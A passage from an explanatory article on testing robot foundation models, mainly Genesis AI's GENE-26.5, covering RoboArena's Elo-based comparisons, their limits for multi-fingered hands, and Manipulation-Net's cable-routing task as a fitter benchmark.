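π0.7's shirt folding makes the model-only approach already look practical for grippers. Genesis AI's argument for designing the hand and model together is stronger for five-fingered hands, which vary much more. But neither DeepMind's 40% result with another company's hand nor Genesis AI's May videos show the benefit of doing so, because Genesis AI probably used bought hands in the videos too. Khosla Ventures has invested in both Genesis AI and Physical Intelligence.

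### Testing GENE-26.5 outside the company

No outside group appears to have published a test of GENE-26.5, and none could run one without Genesis AI's help. Rival models are easier to examine. Generalist gave early-access partners GEN-1 the day it announced the model, and Physical Intelligence gives selected users from a waiting list access to its cloud service.

One shared test is RoboArena, a community-run service described in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*. Volunteers run pairs of policies and compare them, and the results produce Elo ratings like those of chess players. In the standard Elo formula, the expected score of policy A against policy B is

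$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the comparisons, if there are no ties. This is an efficient way to rank models, but a high rating doesn't show that a robot is good enough for a job, because the best of several bad policies also comes top.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to assess policies but often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations. A team that can choose which comparisons to finish can influence the ranking. RoboArena was also designed around a single arm with a two-jaw gripper, so it would test GENE-26.5 without the fingers that distinguish it.

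The cable-routing task in Manipulation-Net is a better fit because it is close to the wire-harness demonstration. Epoch AI recommends this recent benchmark, along with an assembly challenge from the US standards agency NIST, for tracking progress with cables. If the rules allow entrants to use their own hardware, Genesis AI could enter twice, once with the hands from the May videos and once with Genesis Hand 1.0. The difference between the two scores would be the first public measurement of how much the company's own hand helps.
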